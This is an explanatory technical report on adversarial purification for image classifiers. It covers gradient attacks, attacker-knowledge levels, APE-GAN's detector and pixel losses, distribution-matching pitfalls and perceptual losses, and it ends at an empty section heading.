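# Adversarial purification: training networks to remove attacks from inputs before classification

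## What it means to clean an input before classification

Adversarial purification defends machine-learning classifiers, most often image classifiers, against inputs altered to cause a mistake. An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". An attacker can make it return the wrong label by changing the picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Purification puts a second network, the purifier, in front of the classifier to undo the change. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) writes the aim as Pur(x_adv) ≈ x, meaning that the purifier Pur should turn the attacked image x_adv into something close to the clean image x.

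The weakness is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early known attacks of this kind to 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when other researchers showed that the simple linear classifiers in spam filters had adversarial examples. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks by following the gradient.

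### How the gradient guides an attack

Training a classifier uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network with weights θ gives a poor answer for image x with true label y. The training program computes how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same method to compute how the loss changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. The result, written ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel raises the loss and negative if darkening it does.

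The attacker usually works under a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any one pixel. A common value is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter, using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixels and the weights have average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in its worst direction shifts the total by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of pixels.

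A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Take a grey image of 1,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and suppose that natural images consist of 500 neighbouring pairs, both pixels of a pair always being equally bright. The task is to tell bright images from dark ones. A classifier has learned a weight of 1.1 for the left pixel a of each pair and −0.9 for the right pixel b:

$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{500} (1.1\,a_k - 0.9\,b_k) - 50$$

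A positive score means "bright". The rule makes no mistakes on natural images, because the two pixels in each pair are equal and the pair contributes 0.2 times their brightness. An image with brightness 0.6 throughout scores 500 × 0.2 × 0.6 − 50 = 10.

Now the attacker darkens every left pixel by 8/255 (about 0.031) and brightens every right pixel by the same amount. The score falls by 0.031 × (1.1 + 0.9) × 500, or about 31.4, to −21.4. The classifier labels the image "dark", although its average brightness has not changed. The attack would have worked with any change slightly above 0.01 per pixel, which is less than three brightness steps. Random noise of the full 8/255 would typically move the score by only about 1, since most of the small changes cancel.

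A simple purifier for this world replaces both pixels of each pair with their average. The attacked pair (0.569, 0.631) becomes (0.6, 0.6), the score returns to 10, and natural images pass through unchanged. Averaging works because it uses the fact that paired pixels are equal in natural images, which the classifier did not need in order to do well in training.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suspected that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to share the weakness. They first attacked a linear model that told 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. The same method made a multi-layer network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits. Both attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.25 of the brightness range, which is large by today's standards, though a person can still read the digits.

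### Three standard attacks

That recipe is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full permitted amount, in one step, in the direction that raises the loss. This is the worst possible perturbation within the budget for a linear model, but only a good guess for a nonlinear one, because the gradient may change a short distance from the starting point.

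Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

PGD takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. Π denotes this projection, and 𝒮 is the set of permitted perturbations. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This conjecture is a large part of why researchers give more weight to a PGD result than to an FGSM result.

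The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turns the question round. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss, it looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh \omega + 1)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

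Here Z(x')ᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before the last layer turns scores into probabilities. The function f drops to zero once the score of the wrong label t matches the highest other score, and a positive κ requires t's score to be higher by a margin. The constant c sets the weight given to reaching label t relative to keeping the change small, and the attack finds a good value by binary search. The tanh keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner chose to use raw scores after comparing seven candidates for f. The usual training loss did worst, requiring changes up to three times as large as the best candidate did.

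They built the attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, since a better attack may exist, and any accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy the defence can maintain. Hoang and colleagues still list the three methods in 2026 as the common attacks on image classifiers.

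### The purifier in front of the classifier

With a purifier in place, the label comes from

$$\hat{y} = \text{classifier}(\text{purifier}(x))$$

or C(P(x)) for short. *DBLP* (2025) gives the purifier the type P: ℝᵈ → ℝᵈ, which means that an image goes in and an image of the same size comes out. The classifier needs no adjustment to accept it. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, an early system of this kind, set two requirements for an ideal purifier. It should leave the classifier's answers on normal images alone, and it should move attacked images close to normal ones. The requirements pull against each other as soon as the purifier is unsure which kind of image it has received, because the strong smoothing that wipes out an attack also wipes out detail.

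Much of the appeal of purification is that it leaves the classifier unchanged. The main alternative, adversarial training, requires retraining an existing classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising mitigations but notes that it lowers accuracy. *NADD* (2026) adds that it performs worse against kinds of attack that were absent from training. Meng and Chen's purification system uses only the classifier's final output and trains only on normal images.

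The other attraction is that one purifier might serve several classifiers, if nothing in the purifier depends on a particular classifier. *Fragile by Design* (2025) names this independence from the downstream model as a practical advantage, but the evidence on how purifiers behave supports caution about reuse.

In the made-up world above, averaging removed the attack completely, so any classifier behind it would have been safe. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how trained purifiers respond to small perturbations and found that they seldom return the original image. More often, they smooth the perturbation or push it in a consistent direction. What remains may fool one classifier but not another, so each pairing of purifier and classifier needs its own test.

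### What the attacker knows

Those tests depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In an oblivious attack, the attacker knows only the classifier, computes the gradient of L(C(x), y) as if no purifier existed, and submits the resulting input. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, against a classifier and then passes the attacked images through a purifier, without computing gradients through the purifier. It reports standard accuracy (on clean images) and robust accuracy (on attacked ones), and the unprotected classifier's robust accuracy is 0%. Such a test shows only whether a purifier can remove attacks made by someone who did not expect it.

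A better-informed attacker knows the defence's design but not its weights. They can train their own similar purifier, attack it, and hope the same attack works on the real one.

An attacker who knows everything can treat purifier and classifier as a single network. The chain rule supplies the gradient for this full-pipeline attack:

$$\nabla_x L\big(C(P(x)), y\big) = J_P(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(C(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = P(x)}$$

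The matrix J_P(x) describes how each output pixel of the purifier depends on each input pixel. In the example with pairs, averaging followed by the old classifier gives every pixel a weight of 0.1. Opposite changes to the two pixels in a pair now cancel, so the attacker does best by darkening the whole image. A change of 8/255 per pixel lowers the score only from 10 to 6.9. Reaching zero takes a change of 0.1 per pixel, which puts the image on the border between bright and dark. The purifier works in this example because its one rule describes natural images exactly. A learned purifier has no such rule, and it is a neural network with vulnerabilities of its own. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini and Wagner attack through theirs, every resulting image got past it.

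Because some purifiers add random noise as they work, Hoang and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows the random numbers in advance. They grant that this attack is less practical, but it gives a dependable lower bound on accuracy.

The names for these levels differ between sources and are easy to confuse. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses one set, devised for systems that detect attacks, and Meng and Chen use another. The NIST column below applies the agency's general definitions to a purifier.

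| The attacker knows | Meng and Chen | *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the classifier only | blackbox | zero-knowledge | gray-box |
| also the defence's design, without its weights | graybox | limited-knowledge | gray-box |
| everything | whitebox | perfect-knowledge | white-box |

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full access to the target classifier, but Meng and Chen call this case "blackbox". A claim of white-box robustness can therefore refer to the easiest or the hardest test in the table. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, found the same inconsistency across the wider literature on image classification and attributed it to the lack of a formal account of what attackers know.

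### Two min-max problems

The word "adversarial" is similarly confusing when applied to training, because it refers to two different contests. Both are min-max problems, in which one party lowers a quantity while another raises it.

One of them is a search for the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues made it the basis of adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

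The maximization inside the brackets finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most on a particular image, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, the program runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights on the attacked batch, and attacks again because the old perturbations were computed for the old weights. If the worst-case loss is small for an image, no permitted perturbation of it can do much harm, but PGD only estimates the worst case.

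In adversarial training, the search for harmful perturbations matters more than the mere presence of noise. In the 2014 digit experiments of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, training on FGSM images cut the error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The example with pairs shows how the search changes the classifier. A perturbation can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1,000ε for the weights 1.1 and −0.9 but only 100ε for a weight of 0.1 on every pixel. Both rules are equally accurate on natural images, so adversarial training would lead to the second. Averaging each pair and then applying the old classifier computes the same function, so in this example purifying the input gives the same result as retraining the classifier.

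The same search can train a purifier. Keep the classifier C fixed and adjust only the purifier's weights φ:

$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(C(P_\varphi(x + \delta)), y\big)\Big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the classification loss under attack.

The other contest comes from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to make artificial images. A generator G turns random numbers z into images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the real training data. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between them, improving D at telling real from generated images and then G at producing images that D takes for real:

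$$\min_{G} \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

Each network's success depends on the other's weights, which it cannot control, so *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes training as a game rather than ordinary optimisation. In theory, with unlimited capacity, the game ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones, at which point the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every time.

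To build a purifier this way, put it in the generator's place and feed it attacked images instead of random numbers. The discriminator becomes a detector with weights ψ, which learns to tell purified images from clean ones:

$$\min_{\varphi} \max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D_\psi(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{adv}}}\big[\log(1 - D_\psi(P_\varphi(x_{\text{adv}})))\big]$$

The formula contains no classifier and no labels. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs. A purifier that turned every attacked cat into a flawless dog, and every attacked dog into a flawless cat, would leave the detector with nothing to find, but every label would be wrong. Training therefore needs another term that ties the output to the particular input image. The search for the worst perturbation has the opposite problem. It rewards correct labels from one classifier but doesn't measure how the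 purified image looks, so the purifier may learn changes that help only that classifier, making it less likely to work with others.

The phrase "adversarial loss" has two meanings. Mądry and colleagues use it for the loss on the input that the attacker's search finds, whereas GAN papers use it for the term that rewards the purifier when the detector classifies its output as a clean image. This report uses only the GAN meaning from here on.

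A purifier can be trained to satisfy a detector, withstand an attacker, or both. Training for both combines the two objectives, with a weight to balance them, and requires running a new attack for every batch. Training with the detector alone takes less computation because it treats the attacked images as ordinary training data, but it doesn't search for perturbations that would defeat the purifier itself. Shen and colleagues trained their purifier this way, on images they had attacked with FGSM.

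## Training a purifier to deceive a detector

Shen and colleagues named their 2017 system APE-GAN, for "adversarial perturbation elimination with GAN". According to *NADD*, the state of the art among generative models used for purification is now diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps. But APE-GAN is about as simple as a purifier trained against a detector can be, and it makes the main weakness of this approach easy to see.

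### One round of training

Shen and colleagues trained a separate purifier for each of three standard image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The purifier's first layers condense the image into a coarser grid of features, and its later layers expand that grid back to full size. The detector also condenses the image, but outputs only the single probability D.

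On CIFAR-10, a round of training starts with 64 clean images x and an FGSM version x_adv of each, made with a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range. That is about three times the 8/255 common today. The gradient for the attack has to come from some classifier, but the training losses make no use of it. The purifier turns each attacked image into P(x_adv), and the program then adjusts the detector's weights to lower

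$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\log D(x_k) + \log\big(1 - D(P(x_{\text{adv},k}))\big)\Big]$$

The loss is small when D is close to 1 on clean images and close to 0 on purified ones. This is the standard form from Goodfellow and colleagues. The APE-GAN paper instead prints log D(P(x_adv)) as the second term. That loss is lowest when the detector outputs 1 for every image, so the detector would not learn to tell clean images from purified ones. An earlier formula in the same paper has a minus sign in front of this term, which corrects the direction but lets the detector's score grow without limit as D approaches 0. The printed loss is presumably a mistake, since the text describes a detector that separates the two kinds of image.

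Next comes the purifier, with the detector's weights held fixed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pur}} = 0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pix}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pix}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\big(x_{ij} - P(x_{\text{adv}})_{ij}\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[1 - \log D(P(x_{\text{adv},k}))\big]$$

The pixel loss compares each purified image with its own clean original, for an image W pixels wide and H pixels high. The adversarial loss falls as the detector's answer on purified images rises towards 1. (The constant 1 in it has no effect on training.)

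Training the purifier to minimise log(1 − D) instead, the exact opposite of the detector's aim, works badly at the start. Suppose the detector is already good and gives a purified image D = 0.01. If s is the detector's raw score before the last layer turns it into a probability, then log(1 − D) changes at a rate of only 0.01 per unit of s, while −log D changes at a rate of 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended maximising log D for this reason.

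The weights, 0.7 for the pixel loss and 0.3 for −log D, are a poor guide to how much each term influences the purifier, because the two losses differ in scale. An attacked CIFAR-10 image that passes through unchanged has a pixel loss of at most 0.1², or 0.01, while −log D is 0.69 when the detector's output D is 0.5. Each term's influence depends on its gradients, which the paper does not report.

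Shen and colleagues updated the purifier twice in every round because the detector tended to learn much faster, and its loss would otherwise have gone to zero. Such imbalances can make the two networks oscillate or reduce the purifier's outputs to a few images. They trained for two passes through MNIST, ten through CIFAR-10 and thirty through a sample of 50,000 ImageNet images.

### Error rates under oblivious attacks

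The table gives the classifier's error rate in percent, without and then with APE-GAN. All the attacks are oblivious. DeepFool searches for a very small change that moves the input across the border between two classes. JSMA and the L0 version of the Carlini and Wagner attack change few pixels, while the L2 version keeps the total squared change small.

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
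| None (clean images) | 22.9 → 24.0 | 9.9 → 10.3 | 0.8 → 1.2 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 99.7 → 26.1 | 100 → 30.5 | 100 → 1.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 100 → 29.4 | 100 → 46.9 | 100 → 27.0 |
| JSMA | 98.7 → 45.0 | 94.1 → 38.3 | 97.8 → 38.6 |
| DeepFool | 98.4 → 45.9 | 98.3 → 19.2 | 97.1 → 2.2 |
| FGSM | 72.9 → 40.1 | 77.8 → 26.4 | 96.3 → 2.8 |

The purifier trained only on FGSM images, yet it lowered the error under every other attack as well. It raised the error on clean images by 0.4 percentage points for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 points for ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it did worst against the attacks that change few pixels, perhaps because FGSM changes every pixel.

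There is reason to discount the Carlini and Wagner results, which look like the strongest in the table. For that attack on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues used a weaker classifier, which misclassified 20.2% of clean images. Purification brought its error to within about 10 points of that figure, compared with a gap of 16.5 points under FGSM, the attack used in training. A likely explanation is that the Carlini and Wagner attack, at the setting used here, stops almost as soon as the label changes. This leaves the attacked image just across the decision boundary, where nearly any disturbance can move it back.

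Two details in the paper fit this explanation. Shen and colleagues used the Carlini and Wagner attack to make images that would fool one CIFAR-10 classifier, then gave them to a second classifier. The second misclassified only 11.8% of them, compared with 9.9% of clean images. Changing the classifier undid more of the attack than the purifier did. The researchers also had to store the attacked images as unrounded numbers, because rounding to the usual 256 brightness levels seriously degraded them.

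Larger FGSM budgets were much harder to handle. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues compared APE-GAN with adversarial training and with the two combined (error rates in percent):

| FGSM budget | No defence | APE-GAN | Adversarial training | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 77.8 | 26.4 | 12.2 | 23.7 |
| 0.2 | 84.7 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 36.4 |
| 0.3 | 86.3 | 55.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 63.4 | 81.7 | 63.2 |

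The purifier was trained only at a budget of 0.1, and its error more than doubled by 0.3. On MNIST, where it was trained at 0.3, the error stayed at or below 2.8% up to that budget but jumped to 21.0% at 0.4. The top row also shows that combining defences can increase error, since putting the purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier raised it from 12.2% to 23.7%.

But in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the full pipeline and succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

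### The best possible detector

What the adversarial loss teaches the purifier depends on what a good detector responds to. Hold the purifier fixed. Write p(u) for the probability density of clean images at a particular image u, and q(u) for the density of purified ones. Training the detector means raising

$$V(D) = \int \Big[p(u)\log D(u) + q(u)\log\big(1 - D(u)\big)\Big]\,du$$

An unlimited detector can give any answer at any u, independently of its answers elsewhere, so it is enough to maximise a log y + b log(1 − y) at each point, with a = p(u) and b = q(u). The derivative a/y − b/(1 − y) is zero at y = a/(a + b). The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is the maximum:

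$$D^*(u) = \frac{p(u)}{p(u) + q(u)}$$

If an image is three times as common among clean images as among purified ones, the best detector, D*, outputs 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies D* with the Bayes classifier, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes when an image is equally likely to come from either collection.

Now let the purifier vary, with the best detector always in place. With m = (p + q)/2 for the mixture of the two densities, D* equals ½ · p/m, and 1 − D* equals ½ · q/m. Substituting gives

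$$V(D^*) = -\log 4 + \int p \log\frac{p}{m}\,du + \int q \log\frac{q}{m}\,du$$

Each integral is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. The lowest value the purifier can reach is therefore −log 4, and it reaches this only if q = p, meaning that purified images follow exactly the same distribution as clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this proof for an image generator, which the purifier replaces here.

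Short of the optimum, the detector's success rate measures how far apart the distributions are. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, give the formula for image restoration in general:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{TV}}(p, q)$$

Here d_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of images. If that difference is 0.2, the best detector is right 60% of the time.

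A real detector is weaker than D* because it has a limited number of weights and a finite set of training images, and in APE-GAN it is updated once for every two purifier updates. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that under such limits a generator can win the game even when its distribution is far from the real one by the standard measures. If the detector's output stays near 0.5 during training, then, either the purified images match clean ones or the detector may have missed the difference.

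### Passing the detector with every label wrong

Even a perfect detector cannot catch a purifier that turns cats into dogs and dogs into cats if the results are indistinguishable from real images. In a simple example, each image is a single number x, which is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, with equally many of each. The classifier answers "dog" when x(x² − 0.6) is positive and "cat" otherwise, so it labels every clean image correctly. An attacker who can change x by up to 0.3 can move the cats to −0.7 and the dogs to +0.7, where the formula has the opposite sign, so every attacked image gets the wrong label.

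A good purifier sends −0.7 to −1 and +0.7 to +1. Accuracy returns to 100%, and half the outputs are at −1 and half at +1, just like clean images. Now take a purifier that swaps the classes, sending −0.7 to +1 and +0.7 to −1. Half of its outputs are also at −1 and half at +1. At both points the best detector answers

$$D^* = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The detector is left at 0.5, the game stands at its optimum of −log 4, and accuracy is zero.

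The detector also cannot distinguish purifiers that fall between these two. If a purifier keeps the right class with probability δ and swaps it otherwise, its outputs have the same distribution for every δ from 0 to 1, but its accuracy is δ. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a similar two-value example in *ALICE* to show that matching distributions does not determine which input belongs with which output. The number of possible permutations grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, can be permuted in 3,628,800 ways, only one of which keeps every label right. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) observed in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* that a network with enough capacity can map its inputs to any permutation of the target images.

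Unequal class sizes help the detector only a little. If 70% of the images are cats, the straight swap produces 70% dogs, which the detector can notice. But a purifier that ignores its input and outputs −1 (cat) with probability 0.7 and +1 (dog) with probability 0.3 still matches the clean distribution, and it is right only 58% of the time. Blau and Michaeli make the same point about image restoration: natural images drawn at random, without regard to the originals, are indistinguishable from real pictures.

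Trained networks can change classes in this way. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to convert one type of brain scan into another. Half the scans to be converted showed a tumour. For CycleGAN, the system of Zhu and colleagues, they varied the share of real scans shown to the detector that had tumours from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, a separate classifier labelled more of the converted scans as having tumours. At 0%, the networks removed tumours from scans of sick patients, and at 100% they added tumours to scans of healthy ones. The classifier was only 80% accurate, but the changes are also visible in the published images. APE-GAN draws its clean and attacked images from the same training set, so both sets have the same share of each class, and the purifier is not pushed to change classes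 for this reason.

### How the pixel loss rules out the swap

The pixel loss uses information the detector lacks, because it compares the purifier's output with the clean original from which the program made the attacked image. In the one-number example, the correct purifier has a pixel loss of 0. The swapping purifier misses every target by 2, so its pixel loss is 4. Both have the same adversarial loss, so with APE-GAN's pixel-loss weight of 0.7, the swapping purifier's total loss is higher by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Any positive weight would favour the correct purifier. For a purifier that keeps the class with probability δ, the pixel loss is 4(1 − δ), which is lowest at δ = 1.

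Zhu and colleagues trained without paired examples. They added a second network to reverse the first and penalised any failure to recover the original image. This penalty does not prevent the networks from swapping the classes, because swapping twice restores every image. Li and colleagues concluded that paired examples are needed to choose between the correct mapping and the swapped one.

Another option is to show the detector both images in each pair. The true pairs of attacked input and clean original are (−0.7, −1) and (+0.7, +1). The swap produces (−0.7, +1) and (+0.7, −1), which never occur in the training data, so a detector that sees both images can reject them every time. APE-GAN's detector sees only one image at a time, so APE-GAN relies on the pixel loss to prevent the swap.

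In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) measured the effects of adding a pixel loss and of showing the detector the input as well as the output. Their networks turned maps of street scenes, with each region marked "road", "car" and so on, into photographs. A separate network then predicted the label of each pixel in the generated photographs. On real photographs, it labelled 80% of pixels correctly. When the detector saw only the output, accuracy was 22% without pixel loss, because the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the input, and 64% with it. When the detector saw both images, accuracy was 57% without pixel loss and 66% with it. Pixel loss alone, with no detector, gave 42% and blurry pictures.

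A purifier's task is easier than generating a photograph from a map, because its input is already almost the right picture. Even with a small weight on the pixel loss, it is therefore unlikely in practice to turn an image into one of a different class. Newer systems still keep the pixel loss. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), for example, trains its purifier on the absolute pixel difference to preserve labels without losing much accuracy on clean images.

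### When the two losses disagree

In the example so far, the attacked image still reveals its class. Suppose instead that the attacker has a budget of 1 and moves every cat and every dog to 0, so the purifier cannot recover the original. The squared pixel loss is lowest when the purifier outputs the average of the possible originals, which is 0, and the squared error is then 1. But no clean image lies at 0, so the best detector rejects that output every time. Choosing −1 or +1 at random always passes the detector, but it doubles the average squared error to 2 and gives the right label only half the time.

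*A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) proves that a perfect match never has to cost more than this doubling. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the formula for the cases in between:

$$E(W) = E_{\min} + \big(\max\{W_{\text{avg}} - W,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

E(W) is the smallest squared error possible when the outputs lie a distance W from the clean distribution, and W_avg is that distance for the averaging solution. The distance is Wasserstein-2, which measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn their distribution into the clean one. In the example both E_min and W_avg are 1, so E(W) = 1 + (1 − W)². A purifier reaches this error by choosing at random between −(1 − W) and +(1 − W). Blau and Michaeli proved that a trade-off exists for every measure of error, including the distances between network features that perceptual loss uses.

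APE-GAN has a further handicap in ambiguous cases because its purifier cannot choose between outputs at random. It can match the clean distribution only by sending some inputs to −1 and close neighbours to +1. If the switch happens within a distance of 0.01, the output changes 200 times as fast as the input, and an attacker can select the class with a tiny change to the input.

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved a general version of this. Let K be the largest factor by which a restoring network can magnify a difference between two inputs, and let W′ be the distance between its pairs of input and output and the true pairs of input and clean image. Then

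$$K \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W'}} - m_2$$

for positive constants m₁ and m₂ that depend on the problem. As the match improves, the guaranteed sensitivity grows without limit. Their experiments on networks that sharpen low-resolution images agreed: those with a closer match were, on average, easier to attack. The theorem assumes that the damage to the image has destroyed information. How far that holds for small perturbations of photographs is unclear, so it is a reason to test a purifier for this weakness rather than proof that APE-GAN had it.

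### What "hiding the traces" can mean

Training a purifier to deceive a detector can make purified images, as a group, statistically match clean ones. The adversarial loss cannot ensure that each image recovers its own label, because it doesn't compare the purified image with its clean original. A pixel loss adds this comparison, but pixel error is a poor measure of what affects the classifier. If the purifier returns an image attacked at 8/255 unchanged, the pixel loss is at most 0.001, even though the attack is fully intact.

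Even far smaller errors can cause a wrong label. On an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, Carlini and Wagner produced wrong labels of their choice by changing images by an average straight-line distance of 0.43 over their 3,072 colour values. Spread evenly, that is about two brightness steps per value, or a pixel loss of 0.00006. A purifier could come that close to the clean image and the classifier could still give the wrong label, if the remaining error pointed in a harmful direction.

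The detector is useful for perturbations that add little to the pixel loss. FGSM leaves a regular pattern over the whole image, which a network can learn to recognise however little it adds to that loss. The adversarial loss then trains the purifier to remove the pattern. But this works only for patterns the detector has learned to recognise. If an attack leaves a perturbation that is small in pixels and unfamiliar to the detector, neither loss gives the purifier a useful gradient towards removing it, even when that perturbation is what makes the classifier fail.

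## Adding a perceptual loss

A perceptual loss compares two images by their effect on a neural network instead of pixel by pixel. Each layer of an image classifier turns its input into feature maps, grids of numbers that record where a certain pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to patterns closer to the labels. To compute the loss, the training program runs the clean image and the purified image through a trained network F, whose weights stay fixed, and measures how far apart their features are at a chosen layer:

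$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = \big\lVert F(x) - F(P(x_{\text{adv}})) \big\rVert_1$$

An attack that barely changes the pixels must still change the classifier's features to change the predicted label. The perceptual loss can therefore give the purifier a useful gradient where the pixel loss and the detector give none.

### Why a small pixel error can still carry an attack

Training on pixel loss can favour a purifier that leaves the label wrong over one that corrects it. In the made-up example of a classifier of bright and dark images, whose pixels come in equal pairs, an attack of 8/255 per pixel took the score from 10 to −21.4. A purifier that halves the perturbation everywhere cuts the squared pixel loss from 0.00098 to 0.00025, but the score is still −5.7 and the label is still wrong. A purifier that removes the attack completely but leaves random noise of 8/255 per pixel has a loss of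 0.00098, four times as high, yet the noise moves the score by only about 1 and the label is right.

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, applied Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's argument about linear models to partial purification. If the purifier shrinks the perturbation to a fraction s of its size, the shift in the model's output shrinks to the same fraction. If it instead removes the perturbation from some pixels and leaves it on a fraction s of them, the expected shift is also s times the original. An attack of 16 brightness steps that is reduced to one step keeps a sixteenth of its strength, which can be enough to fool the classifier in an image with many pixels. Liu and colleagues concluded that a purifier has to remove the perturbation completely. Their algebra does not support so strong a conclusion, since removing a little over two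 thirds is enough in the example with pairs.

Deep networks make the problem worse, as Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found on ImageNet in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained two purifiers to minimise the absolute pixel error. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it. The other was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past the narrow part, and which estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. Under oblivious attacks with a budget of 16/255, the average pixel error without a purifier was 0.0437, and the classifier was right 14.4% of the time. The U-Net cut the error to 0.0164, but accuracy fell slightly, to 13.8%. The autoencoder raised accuracy to 36.7%, even though it left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-Net (0.0360).

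To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the remaining error through the classifier. At each layer l they computed

$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(x_p) - f_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert}$$

where f_l(x) stands for the features of the clean image at that layer and f_l(x_p) for those of the altered one. They averaged this over 30 attacked images. After purification by the U-Net the error was small at the pixels, but it grew from layer to layer. By the top it was close to that of an unpurified attack and far above that of random noise. They called this the error amplification effect. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates it with a picture adapted from Xie and colleagues, in which the perturbation is invisible in the photograph but obvious in the feature maps.

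### Guiding the purifier with the classifier's own features

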